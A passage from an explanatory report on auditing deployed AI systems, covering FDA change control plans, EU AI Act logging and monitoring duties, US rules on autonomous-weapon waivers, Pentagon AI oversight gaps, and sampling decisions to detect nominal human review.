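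A single fault in a shared model can also cause errors in many roles. If the model misreads amounts written out in words, it may mislabel emails, hold legitimate transfers and misjudge loan applicants. A second copy used to check the first may make the same mistake. When an organization finds an error in one role, it should test for it in the others, much as Duke extended its ban on dose calculations to every use of Scout. It can also release updates first in roles where mistakes do little harm. This can reveal faults that affect every role before the update reaches higher-stakes roles, but not faults that appear only in the cases those roles handle.

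The maker of a medical device can avoid a new application for each update by agreeing on a *predetermined change control plan* with the FDA. The plan, submitted with the original application, describes the changes, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, it might let a maker retrain triage software on images from new scanners, as long as the software's sensitivity on a set test stays above a stated minimum.

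The changes must stay within the product's intended use, so a maker can't use a plan to turn triage software into a diagnostic device. A sensible plan for a product like Aidoc's, which looks for 14 conditions, would set a minimum performance level for each, because an improvement on a common condition could hide a decline on a rare one. Plans suit routine retraining better than a switch to a new general-purpose model, because a maker can hardly describe the effects of such a switch beforehand.

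### What auditors can demand

The EU's AI Act will give auditors of high-risk systems more records. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the systems, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under the July 2026 amendment, both articles take effect with the other high-risk duties, in December 2027 for credit scoring and August 2028 for medical devices.

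Six months, the minimum period for keeping logs, is too short for some roles. A patient whose retinopathy the software misses may not be tested again for a year, and the MASAI trial counted cancers for two years after screening. A hospital that kept logs for only six months would delete the records of many errors before anyone discovered them.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. It is less clear when they take effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment kept the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly lists both articles as applicable from that date for some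 AI in regulated products. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until 2027 and 2028, so authorities may struggle to enforce either article before then. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until September 2, 2027.

The amendment also gives the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, power to enter a company's premises, copy its records and order it to provide access to its AI systems. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems within very large online platforms. A bank that provides its own credit-scoring system would generally answer to its national financial supervisor.

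Auditors can use incident reports to find faults, but they can't calculate an error rate from them without knowing how often the system was used. Ten incidents could come from 1,000 uses or a million. The reports also include only the errors somebody noticed.

The US Congress requires some disclosure about autonomous weapons. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, archived by AGORA, requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. Parts of it may be classified.

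Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the law doesn't require another notice when the Pentagon extends a waiver. Earlier laws require annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029 and a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress should learn of a new version even if the public doesn't. But a weapon exempt from senior review needs no waiver, so it triggers no notice. The notices also don't have to include error rates.

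Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The law defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, but Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most consequential systems may have fewer. An office assistant with 10,000 users would qualify, but a targeting program used by 40 analysts might not, even though its errors could kill people.

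In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon oversees its AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February and that its central AI office had problems with coordination and staffing. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorized positions. Officials also said that AI weapons and projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). In August 2025, the Pentagon moved the central AI office under the official in charge of research and engineering, which may make it harder for the office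 to object to a project that official supports.

GAO's audit covered guidance, implementation and oversight across the Pentagon, but checking whether a system's effective role matches its stated one requires examining individual decisions. Austria's data protection authority did this on a small scale in 2025, when it traced a rejected energy contract to a credit score and found no human involvement. An auditor could do the same for a random sample of a model's outputs, following each one to the action it led to and recording what the reviewer saw, how long they spent on it and whether they changed anything. If the sheet lists a loan officer as the decision-maker but the logs show approvals every four seconds, the auditor should assess the model as if it were making the decisions.
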